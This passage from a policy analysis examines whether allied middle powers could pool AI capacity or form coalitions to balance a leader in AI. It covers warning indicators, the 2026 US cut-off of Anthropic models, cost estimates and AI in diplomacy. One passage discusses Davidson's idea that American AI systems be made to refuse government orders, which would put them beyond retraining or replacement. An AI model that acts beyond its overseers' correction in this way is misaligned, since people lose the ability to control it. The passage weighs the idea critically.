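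Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 also do better on many hard problems when they spend more computing time on each answer. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) point out in *AI and International Security* that this makes a model's abilities harder to judge, because a model that fails a task with little computing time may succeed with more. A leader could therefore gain new abilities by taking its data centres off commercial work and concentrating them on a few problems. Pruet and colleagues suggest that governments track how long a country would need to do this. If a country could do it in a few weeks, eighteen months of watching it build data centres would not help.

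Companies may also use their best models internally before anyone outside can test them. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. Other governments learned what the model could do because OpenAI wanted to publicise it. A leading state that feared a coalition would have a reason to keep such abilities secret.

### How much of the research AI does

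If AI systems take over AI research, a lead could widen without much new construction, so other states have the most reason to want a reliable measure of that automation. The available measures come mainly from the companies themselves. Anthropic stated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May.

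OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

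If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. At 50% it would go twice as fast, and at 90% ten times. The 1.35 figure is probably too high for August 2026, because leading a task under supervision is less than doing it alone. But if the share keeps rising, most of the acceleration will come near the end of that rise, when other states have the least time left to respond.

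Outside evidence suggests that no self-sustaining speed-up had begun by autumn 2026. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by a steady 14 points or so a year since September 2024. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The index is better evidence than these two cases, but it does not yet fully reflect Anthropic's reported jump in AI help between February and August 2026, because many of the models built with that help had not appeared by September. Its steady rise is therefore good evidence about the past two years but weak evidence about 2027.

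### Capability, growth and hostile use

| Warning of | Where it would appear | Likely timing | Why it might fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greater AI capability | Construction, chip sales, tests of released models | One to three years before a large rise in compute | Better algorithms and unreleased models |
| Faster growth | Statistics on investment and output | Up to a year or so after it begins | Governments may take it for an ordinary boom |
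| Hostile use | Threats, military preparations, cyberattacks | Days ahead, or not at all | The victim may not know who is responsible |

Other states can infer little about growth from data centres so far. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. In the model of full automation that produced 18% growth, the economy invests 56% of its output, most of it necessarily outside data centres. Other states would learn more by watching for a steep rise in total investment and for factories that make robots in very large numbers.

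The building boom is also weak evidence because investors might have paid for it even if explosive growth were not coming. Suppose a government sees a 5% chance of such growth in the next ten years, and thinks a boom in data centres would be 95% likely if the growth were coming and 60% likely if it were not. Seeing the boom should then raise its estimate to only 7.7%. Investors themselves have doubts. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost a combined $900 billion in market value on one day in October 2026 after they reported their results. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) notes that spending had pushed cash flow below zero at Google, Meta and Amazon.

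How much time other states have to form a coalition depends on which warnings they are willing to act on. Suppose the leader's growth jumps to 30%, and it outproduces everyone else combined after 4.7 years. If other states act on construction they can see eighteen months before the jump, *s* is −1.5 and they have 6.2 years. If they wait for a full year of growth figures, *s* is 1 and they have 3.7 years. By the longer count, the coalition against the Soviet Union took six years to form.

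Other states could not tell from construction or growth figures how the leader means to use its strength. Governments usually learn this from threats or troop movements, but a cyberattack needs no troops. Even when Iraq's neighbours could see its army on the Kuwaiti border in July 1990, most did not expect an invasion.

### A reason to wait

Experts disagree about when AI will be able to do this much. Scher and colleagues cite forecasters whose median dates for the automation of AI research run from 2028 to 2033. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, if it comes this century. The dates differ partly because the survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures, none of whom was confident of predicting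 the future of AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told them that decision-makers are torn between "'this will end the human race' and 'this can't add 4 digit numbers'".

A government can use this disagreement in a simple calculation. Suppose a year of serious preparation costs 1% of output and being too late costs 50%. Preparing this year is worthwhile if there is more than a 2% chance that waiting a year would make it too late. Suppose also that if the dangerous technology arrives in a given year, the earlier delay has a one-in-four chance of deciding the outcome.

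| Whom the government believes | Chance of arrival per year | Chance that a year's delay is fatal | Prepare now? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts with a median of 2030 | 16% | 4.0% | Yes |
| Experts with a median of 2050 | 2.8% | 0.7% | No |
| Both equally | 9.4% | 2.3% | Yes, narrowly |

These numbers are invented, but many other numbers would show the same pattern. A government that is honestly unsure should often prepare, because most of the risk comes from the early dates. But a government that wants to put off the expense can always find respectable experts who say it has time. In 1938, British and French ministers may have believed inflated figures for German strength for a similar reason.

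### Recognising a decisive lead too late

CNAS warns that the emergence of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable, and the same is true of the point at which a lead becomes decisive. Whether a lead is decisive depends on whether the leader's AI can defeat particular defences, which nobody can be certain of until someone tries. Pruet and colleagues give the example of planning. Some military moves look attractive but lead to disaster several steps later. If the leader's AI can look further ahead than its opponent's, the leader can set traps that the opponent cannot detect, and the opponent learns that its AI is worse at planning when it falls into one.

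Discoveries can also stay secret for a long time. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, invented public-key cryptography and kept it to itself for years before other researchers published the idea. Pruet and colleagues worry that AI might make militarily important discoveries inside a data centre, with almost nothing for outsiders to observe. Several countries' nuclear deterrents depend on submarines that are hard to find. If AI helped a leading state find them, the countries relying on them might still believe the submarines were safe.

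The same uncertainty would restrain the leader, which could not be sure that an untested advantage would work against a nuclear-armed opponent. The leader would also have to build any hardware its AI designed, and other states might notice large numbers of new sensors or missiles. Late recognition is therefore most plausible for advantages in computer networks and secret scientific knowledge, and less plausible for anything that needs factories.

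States that expect to recognise the danger only when it is too late may act too early. Pruet and colleagues find that if AI improves gradually, a country that has fallen behind does worse by attacking the leader's AI projects than by waiting. If a small improvement could suddenly bring decisive advantage, an early attack becomes more tempting. A government that trusts its warning system can wait, so better monitoring is worthwhile even if the coalition never forms.

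### Which stage warning would shorten

Warning mainly helps states recognise the threat sooner, which is the first of the four stages of forming a coalition. CNAS recommends that Washington track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems, and other governments could do the same. Agreeing on thresholds in advance might help more than collecting extra data. If several states had agreed, for example, to start joint talks after two years of total investment above 35% of output, they would have less room to argue about what the figures meant.

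Warning would do much less to settle quarrels among the partners, which may have nothing to do with the threat, as before 1914. It could even slow the bargaining over who pays, because each government has more time to try to shift the cost to others when the threat is several years away.

Early warning helps a coalition only if its members start building forces sooner, because the forces take just as long to build. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, assumes that if Europe decided in 2026 to build much more computing capacity, most of it would arrive in 2030 or 2031. That four- or five-year wait is longer than the roughly eighteen months of warning that construction elsewhere would typically give. Governments would therefore have to start building before the signals were conclusive.

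The German naval law of 1898 is a useful precedent because it gave other states about as clear a warning as construction can. Germany announced the programme publicly, the ships took years to build, and their purpose was plainly military, unlike that of a data centre. Britain responded by building more ships, but its ententes with France and Russia came six and nine years after the law.

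## Could allies pool enough AI capacity to stay in reach?

A group of rich middle powers could probably afford to build one AI developer as capable as the American leaders. This would cost about $500 billion over four years, according to the most detailed estimate, or roughly 0.6% of the European Union's output each year if the EU paid alone. The group could not afford an industry the size of America's, and even a single developer would depend on American chips. A bigger problem than money may be that the United States can weaken the group by offering a good deal to one member at a time.

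### Whom the middle powers pool with

Middle powers could pool their AI capacity with each other, with China or with the United States, and each choice would affect the race differently.

| Partners | Leader they face | What pooling would change | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle powers alone | United States or China | Adds another developer of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones of the day | The chips come from an American company |
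| Middle powers and China | United States | China gains chip-making equipment and customers, and the middle powers gain a second supplier of AI | The middle powers would depend on Beijing instead of Washington |
| United States and its allies | China | A leading American bloc grows from about a quarter of world output to more than half | Washington could withdraw the allies' access |

At a lunch during the G7 summit in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Canada backed the idea, but the lunch produced no binding agreement. An ally that joined out of fear of China would be balancing, but one that worried more about American dominance would be bandwagoning, because the factories and data centres it contributed would add to the American lead.

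Pooling the computing power that middle powers already own would not get them far. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a research group at Oxford, puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. In October 2025 the known American clusters had computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 H100 chips, the Chinese ones 231,000, and those of the other six G7 countries together 79,000. These counts come from Epoch AI's list, which misses many clusters, so they are only a rough guide. On these figures, if American capacity doubled every year, the other six would have to nearly quadruple theirs every year for four years to catch up.

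### The Oxford blueprint

Allies can split the cost of training a model, which stays the same however many countries use it, but the cost of running it grows with use. If training costs *M*, each of *n* equal partners pays *M*/*n* plus the cost of its own use. Abecassis and colleagues conclude that no middle power can stay at the frontier alone without something like a war economy, but that a group of them could.

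The memo projects that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. Both projections extend past growth rates, and the memo notes that people close to the industry expect much higher costs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had forecast runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026, while the trend gives about $1.1 billion for that year.

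The partners would also share people and data. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and Abecassis and colleagues think that a well-funded project could "call home" many of them. That number makes recruitment look easier than it would be, since it would count someone born in France who has spent a whole career in California. The case for sharing data is more modest because most training data is public, but companies pay experts heavily to label and correct the rest, and partners could split that cost.

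Abecassis and colleagues also considered a cheaper option, which was to use open models to copy the leaders a few months later. They rejected it partly because licences restrict some of these models (Meta's prohibits most military uses) and partly because security agencies will probably stop companies from releasing the most dangerous ones. In their view, buying access to closed models is no safer, since the supplier can limit or end the service.

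### The cut-off of June 2026

Seven months later, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff, and Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. Fortune (2026) reported that it did so that evening. The government used an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the extension of export controls to models and to access to them as unprecedented.

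The government acted because it believed that users could get round Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks, which Anthropic disputed. It was not targeting allies, and Americans lost the models too, so the episode opened no growth gap. But it hurt allies' defences. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, a French report, says that about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries lost their access to Mythos 5, which they had for finding weaknesses in systems such as power, water and telecommunications.

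Allied governments reacted within days, and the first reported move was a request for an exemption. By 15 June, according to Ingham (2026), in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*, the British government was lobbying the White House for special treatment. Two days later, Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, reported that Washington had given the request "zero chance". However, vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026), a Russian summary of British and American press reports, says that the prime minister's spokesman denied that Britain had made any such request.

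The EU and Canada spoke of independence. Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7* quotes the EU on its need for "technological sovereignty" but adds that Mistral, the leading French AI company, was seeking money at a valuation about one-fortieth of Anthropic's. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, wanted to "build out and diversify", according to Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). At the G7 lunch on 17 June, however, European leaders mainly asked to share American models. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that the German chancellor and the president of the European Commission both did so. Delegations also discussed a "trusted partner" status that would exempt some countries and companies. Clubic reports that they reached no agreement, and that Washington would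 have defined the status and could have revoked it.

The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, eighteen days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). No coalition in the earlier table formed nearly that fast, so this case doesn't show whether a longer cut-off would have produced one. In late June the EU joined the American-led Pax Silica partnership, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) records. France had at first opposed joining. The EU must have been preparing to join before the cut-off, and the cut-off did not stop it.

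Britain lost access again in the autumn. Its AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, had examined every earlier Anthropic model of this kind before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the institute did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later reported that Washington had asked American companies to withhold their models, then changed its mind after a British minister lobbied it. This was the second time in four months that Britain had responded to a loss of access by lobbying Washington. By the time Washington reversed the request, the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent study of what losing access would mean, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой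 ИИ-модели*, an Azerbaijani summary of a Financial Times report.

### The price of one frontier developer

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, estimated the cost of the alternative in *The Moonshot* (2026) within days of the June order. He had long been sceptical of such projects and still thinks governments will not pay for one, but he wanted to know what a serious attempt would need.

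| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips, installed in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit opposition at home, such as cheaper electricity and money for regions that host data centres | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for the American shares they would give up | 65 |
| Buying the useful parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented computing power and public supercomputers, to start work early | 25 |
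| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| American AI coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100. The data centres would draw 5–6 gigawatts, five or six times as much as the largest site working in November 2026. Leicht says his figures could be off by a lot but should have the right order of magnitude. Some are inconsistent. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers over four years, but at his stated salaries of $5–8 million a year, they would cost less than $5 billion. Correcting this hardly changes the total, because chips make up more than half of it.

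Leicht's hardware estimate is about seven times the $40 billion total of the Oxford memo's projections for each year's largest cluster from 2025 to 2028. He also counts the computing power that researchers need for experiments and for the AI agents that write most of their code. He warns that the low training costs reported for Chinese models cover only the final run, whereas Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence that focus can make up for having less money. The record since then supports Leicht, at least for Mistral. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found that by the end of July 2026 no developer in the twenty jurisdictions had trained a frontier model, defined by the computing threshold in a Californian law. Mistral and Canada's Cohere both fell below that threshold.

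Brookings, a Washington think tank, was more pessimistic than Leicht because it set a higher bar. It expected five American companies to spend over $700 billion in 2026, a sum that no coalition of middle powers could approach. Leicht's project would spend about $125 billion a year, less than a fifth as much. The two estimates are compatible because American companies buy much of their equipment to serve customers, and a project that only did research and trained models would need far less. A coalition could therefore afford to match one laboratory, but not the whole industry.

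Brookings recommends that middle powers specialise in AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where American companies are less entrenched and buyers care who controls the system. This would also be expensive, at an estimated several hundred billion dollars over several years. China is also strong here, having installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and Brookings advises against competing with it on price.

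Leicht has said that the price of the frontier project rises by about $100 billion for every six months that governments wait. If it kept rising at that rate, a coalition that took six years to form, as the one against the Soviet Union did by the longer count, would have to pay $1.7 trillion. He hopes that the project could release a frontier model within two years of its launch. That would require fast construction, and his example is Germany, which built terminals for liquefied gas in ten months after Russia cut supplies in 2022. The project would also rely on rented computers. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent one large cluster, so the whole $25 billion budget would cover twenty months of that.

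The most awkward item is the chips, which the project would have to buy from Nvidia while competing with American AI companies. The US government had just treated a frontier model as too dangerous for foreigners, so it would be unlikely to ignore foreigners building their own. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would respond to a block on chips by withholding materials and machines that American chip production needs, including ASML's machines. Nvidia would then have its own reasons to lobby for the project. Brookings rejects this approach because it argues that open threats would bring on the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It prefers stockpiling chips and using software that can move between suppliers.

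### Is second place worth anything?

Abecassis and colleagues think the money would be well spent even if the project never reached the frontier, because members would keep the researchers, the data and the infrastructure. Leicht thinks a project that fell just short of the frontier would be almost useless as a defence. If Washington lets allies use the best models, they can simply import them. If it withholds them, a developer that is behind can't learn by observing what they do, and it falls further behind.

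This argument assumes that governments know which of the two situations they are in. In June 2026 they did not know whether the cut-off would last eighteen days or be permanent, and a domestic model six months behind the best would have been a useful reserve in either case. A short lag may also be bearable economically, since a one-year lag in the earlier illustration raised the leader's share of world output by only five percentage points. Leicht's all-or-nothing position makes more sense if growth is superexponential, or if the newest models can do something militarily important that last year's cannot.

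### Trading chips for access

Tom Davidson, whose essay on outgrowing the world supplied the growth model used earlier, advises middle powers against building frontier models. In another essay for Forethought, he argues that they should sell the United States what it needs to stay ahead of China, including chips and chip-making equipment, and insist on access to American AI in return. Their companies would get the same commercial terms as American ones, and their armed forces would get comparable access. Middle powers could make a cut-off more costly for American companies by hosting their data centres, using their products widely and buying large stakes in them. He thinks access could be enough because most factories and workers are outside the United States.

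The bargain needs a credible threat, and the only one Davidson sees is that middle powers would sell their equipment to China if Washington refused access and Beijing offered it. He admits this is far outside what governments currently consider.

The threat has other weaknesses. Brookings notes that American export rules cover some chip-making equipment that foreigners build with American technology, so Washington could forbid part of the sale. The threat would also take effect more slowly than an American cutoff. Anthropic switched off its models within hours of the order. If ASML stopped deliveries, American data centres would keep running on the chips they had, and a shortage would appear only as factories needed new machines. South Korea could do damage sooner by withholding advanced memory chips, but it relies on American protection against North Korea.

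Contracts with AI companies give allies limited protection. Anthropic thought the June order was a mistake but obeyed it. President Macron made a better argument for access at the G7, saying that American AI companies would also suffer if Washington could cut off access overnight.

Davidson expects middle powers' bargaining power to shrink as the United States pulls ahead. He therefore wants them to use it early to secure a permanent guarantee that the most powerful American systems are designed to refuse any order to attack or subjugate other countries. He concedes that this would bind Washington only if it could no longer retrain or replace those systems, which would mean giving up some control of its armed forces to AI. It is hard to imagine an American government agreeing to this, or a foreign government being able to verify that it had complied.

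### A coalition against superintelligence

Middle powers could also try to stop the race. Under one draft agreement, they would deter every state, including both superpowers, from building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and would restrict AI services from them. If an outsider continued forbidden research, members would jointly impose a fixed series of penalties, escalating from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, the agreement would let members claim a right of self-defence. Inspectors would work under rules like those in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted.

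The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's output and 20% of its people. The usual candidates, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, could meet only the output condition, because together they have about 760 million people, or 9% of the world's population. India or several other populous countries would also have to join. At the G7 summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for unrestricted access to advanced models, which is close to the opposite of what the agreement would require.

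This coalition would not need a frontier model or $500 billion, but its members would have to give up much of their AI trade with the United States and China, which most of them were trying to protect in June. It would also have to act early because, as the draft acknowledges, a superpower that believed a decisive advantage was close might tolerate total isolation for a while. Its supporters hope that each new member would increase the losses from staying outside, until even the superpowers preferred to join.

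### Offers to leave

All these coalitions are vulnerable because the leader can win over one member more easily than it can fight the whole group. Leicht expects Washington to offer a close ally, most likely Britain, data-centre investment and exemptions from export controls, and doubts that the ally would refuse. He also doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea could be relied on to join, since all three want American security guarantees. He therefore proposes a core of the EU, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to the others.

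This affects the coalition's size as well as its unity. At market exchange rates, the core's output is somewhat smaller than America's, but with Britain, Japan and South Korea it would be somewhat larger than America's. The core alone would also lack South Korean memory chips, an important part of any threat to withhold supplies.

But a larger group has more members who might leave. Suppose a project needs all its members for four years, and each has an independent 5% chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that all of them stay is 54% with three members and 29% with six. Counting the EU as one member understates the risk, because its 27 governments must agree unanimously on its long-term budget.

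One departure from a coalition can lead to others. Suppose four equal members run a project that would be worth 200 to each if it succeeded. It has a 60% chance of success with all four, and each departure lowers that by 15 percentage points, so staying is initially worth 120 to each member. The leader offers any member that leaves guaranteed access worth 100. A member that could also take back the 30 it had paid in would get 130 by leaving, so it would go. If its money was locked in, it would stay. But once any member had left, staying would be worth only 90 to the others, and the offer of 100 would tempt all of them even with their money locked in.

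Leicht and Brookings both propose ways to make staying more valuable. Leicht would have members irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the outset. Each would own part of the company and lose its stake if it left early. To keep decision-making workable, countries outside the core could buy guaranteed access but would not get full voting rights. Brookings would give members access to shared computers and models in proportion to their contributions, and only while they kept contributing. Large decisions would need a supermajority, so no single member could block them. Members could keep their own deals with American and Chinese companies if they did not pass on shared assets or weaken the coalition's security.

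That last rule is realistic, since no government would join if it had to give up American AI on the first day. But it also leaves open the channel the leader would use to make its offers. Locked-in money protects best against the first departure, but in the example above it does not prevent the second.

Brookings also proposes that governments promise to buy the coalition's products. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, far more than any AI budget, and some of that money could pay for AI without a new tax or common debt. Suppliers from Europe, Japan and South Korea could bid for public contracts in one another's markets. Companies that came to depend on these orders would lobby their governments to stay in the coalition.

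### The Airbus precedent

Supporters of pooling often point to Airbus, the European aircraft maker. A 2025 opinion article in the Taipei Times calls for an "Airbus for AI", a public-private laboratory that would train open models for anyone to build on. Brookings compares Airbus with Gaia-X, a European plan for shared cloud computing that produced years of standards work but no rival to the American companies. Airbus was a company with its own money, binding orders from customers, and responsibility for delivering aircraft, whereas Gaia-X was an association in which nobody had to deliver a product.

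Airbus also survived the loss of a partner. Britain joined France and West Germany in 1967 to develop the first aircraft, but its government withdrew in 1969. The project continued because West Germany was willing to pay more. A British company kept making the wings under contract, and Britain returned as a partner ten years later. The first Airbus depended on American engines, much as an AI project would depend on Nvidia. Washington allowed their sale, but American officials in 1972 did not think a European airliner would threaten national security.

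Airbus also took until 2003, 33 years after its founding, to deliver more airliners than Boeing, and Boeing's aircraft could not speed up their own development as AI might. Abecassis and colleagues cite other joint ventures, including the physics laboratory CERN and the experimental fusion reactor ITER, but concede that an AI project would have to move much faster. ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006 and expect research to begin in 2034.

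### What governments had agreed by autumn 2026

| Project | Who takes part | Position by September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI gigafactories | The EU, its member states and private investors | Tender opened on 30 July for up to seven large data centres |
| Canada's plan for an alternative to the big AI companies | Middle powers and "like-minded" countries | Announced in early June, before the cut-off |
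| Apertus, an open language model | Swiss developers, with computers in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia | In public use since 2025 |
| Cohere's purchase of Aleph Alpha | A Canadian and a German company | Completed earlier in 2026 |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories led by the United States | EU joined in late June |

None of these is a joint frontier developer. Countries share computers to run Apertus, but it is a small model, and one of the hosts is Amazon's Swiss operation. The largest efforts outside the EU are national. In Japan, 44 companies and other organisations have invested in Noetra, which is developing models for robots and plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. South Korea's government supports several competing groups of Korean companies. Brookings suggests starting a joint project around Noetra with a few governments and adding members later.

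The EU's programme has the most public money of the projects in the table, but it has shrunk since 2025. In February of that year the European Commission spoke of €20 billion for gigafactories as part of a wider investment drive. The July 2026 tender offers up to €10 billion of public money, about half of it from Brussels, and is meant to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Together that is €30 billion, or about $35 billion, which is 7% of Leicht's estimate. In their memo, Abecassis and colleagues expected five sites with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the first is now due around the middle of 2028. Seven such sites would have some 700,000 chips, less than a quarter of what Leicht thinks one frontier developer needs.

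American policy may also discourage new projects. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had signed a statement on AI with the United States. According to Brookings, the draft says they cannot belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. It was probably aimed at an AI organisation that China launched in July with 29 founding members, but the wording could also cover a project that middle powers set up among themselves. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

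## Could AI speed up how states decide and ally?

AI could speed up the analysis and paperwork behind an alliance, but these have seldom taken up most of the time needed to form one. If an alliance takes ten years to form, four of them spent on analysis and negotiation, and AI does both ten times faster, the alliance still takes 6.4 years. Governments already use AI to draft and translate documents. The evidence that it could help them judge a threat or strike a bargain comes mostly from games and role-playing exercises.

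Few researchers have studied the question. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records of research published between 2018 and April 2026 and found 12 papers that evaluated AI for foreign policy. Ministries may run their own tests, but they and their suppliers have reasons not to publicize failures.

### What AI could do at each stage

| Stage | What AI could do | Best evidence so far | Still only a proposal |
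| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising the threat | Analyse intelligence and forecast events | Forecasts about as accurate as experts' | Reliable judgements of a government that is hiding its aims |
| Settling quarrels | Search for trades that both sides would accept | Alliances in a board game | Settling real disputes between governments |
| Bargaining over who pays | Draft and translate agreements, check that partners keep their promises | Routine drafting and translation in ministries | Automatic checks that partners trust |
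| Building joint forces | Plan operations and supplies | A shared AI system for NATO's commanders | Getting ships, shells and trained troops sooner |

By early 2026, AI could forecast world events about as accurately as experts, according to Pruet and colleagues. Forecasters can practise on events because they soon learn whether they were right. Governments' intentions are harder to judge, as Pozniak and Sania explain, because governments misrepresent what they want, leaving few true answers to check a model against. In 1938 a good model might have corrected the inflated counts of German divisions, but ministers who did not want to fight could have found another excuse to wait.

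The best evidence on whether AI could help states settle quarrels comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command the European powers of 1901 and have to make alliances to win. In 2022 Cicero, a program built by Meta, negotiated with people in 40 online games and scored more than twice their average. Language models are less impressive at other kinds of negotiation. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) cites a study of 35 negotiation tasks in which GPT-4 did well overall but had trouble adapting its strategy. Diplomacy also has fixed rules, whereas governments can bring any subject into a negotiation. AI might have found a trade like Egypt for Morocco, the core of the 1904 entente, more quickly than diplomats did. But each government would first have had to tell the system what it was willing to give up, and trust that the other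 side couldn't find out.

Drafting and translation are the most established uses of AI in diplomacy. The US State Department has an internal chatbot, StateChat, that helps its staff draft, summarise and translate documents. Such tools could save significant time on a long treaty. Canada and the European Union announced in September 2014 that they had concluded their trade talks, but legal checks, translation and changes to a chapter on investment disputes took until mid-2016.

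AI could also help partners check on one another, for example by comparing satellite images and delivery records with what each has promised. Promises about AI itself are harder to check. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that even full access to a model may not reveal why it produces a given answer. Governments then have to rely on audits and certificates from institutions that both sides trust. Tran thinks technically capable countries between the great powers, such as Singapore, could provide them.

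NATO has already moved quickly on joint planning. In March 2025 it bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir to combine intelligence from many sources for commanders. The purchase came six months after NATO first stated its requirements, which is very fast for the alliance. But shared software does not make ministries cooperate. A NATO–Ukraine training centre in Poland ran an exercise in which allies faced cyber, physical and information attacks at the same time. According to FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, the teams coordinated less well than a real crisis would require. The brief quotes an assessment that ministries "work beside each other but not with each other".

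### How much time this would save

Let *A* be the part of the formation lag *F* that consists of analysis and negotiation, and *m* the factor by which AI speeds up that part. If the stages follow one another, the new lag is

*F* − *A*(1 − 1/*m*).

With *F* = 10, *A* = 4 and *m* = 10, this gives 10 − 4 × 0.9 = 6.4 years. The figures are invented, and the table shows how the result changes with *A* and *m*.

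| Analysis and negotiation within a ten-year lag | Lag if AI doubles their speed | Lag if AI makes them ten times faster | Lag if they take no time at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 9.0 years | 8.2 years | 8 years |
| 4 years | 8.0 years | 6.4 years | 6 years |
| 8 years | 6.0 years | 2.8 years | 2 years |

The share of the lag that AI can speed up matters more than how much AI speeds it up. In the four-year case, making that share instantaneous rather than ten times faster would save less than five additional months.

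A saving of 3.6 years would still help against a moderately fast leader. Suppose again that the leader starts with a quarter of world output, everyone else grows at 3%, and the warning comes when the leader's growth begins. If a worldwide coalition needs ten years to get ready, it will be ready before the leader outproduces all its members combined only if the leader grows by less than 15% a year. If it needs 6.4 years, the limit rises to about 22%. If the leader grows at 30%, the coalition would be too late either way.

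Past alliances give some idea of how large *A* might be. Britain and France negotiated the entente of 1904 in about nine months, and Britain and Russia took about fifteen months to reach theirs in 1907. Talks therefore took up about two of the nine years between the first German naval law and the completion of the Triple Entente. For much of the remaining time, governments did not yet want an agreement. Russia became much more willing after Japan defeated it in 1905. If AI had made the talks ten times faster, it would have saved less than two years. The allies later negotiated the North Atlantic Treaty in nine months, but they did not set up an integrated command until the Korean War.

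The estimated time saved should be lower for two more reasons. Quicker talks save less time if governments are already rearming while they talk, as Britain and France were in the 1930s. Officials also have to read the analysis, consult colleagues and decide, and AI speeds up these steps less than it speeds up the writing. If these steps took half of the four years, the lag would be 8.2 years.

The officials and experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed often described adoption as the main obstacle. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Pruet and colleagues leave open whether AI could negotiate better than people or greatly speed up decisions in complex operations.

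### What officials did when they thought time was short

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, runs role-playing exercises called Day After AGI to see how officials might respond to sudden advances in AI. Rich Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the first year, with more than 1,400 hours of players' time. Each two-hour run has ten to sixteen players. In most published scenarios they act as the president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser.

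*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario closest to a growth race, which RAND ran six times. Players first received intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted direct government support.

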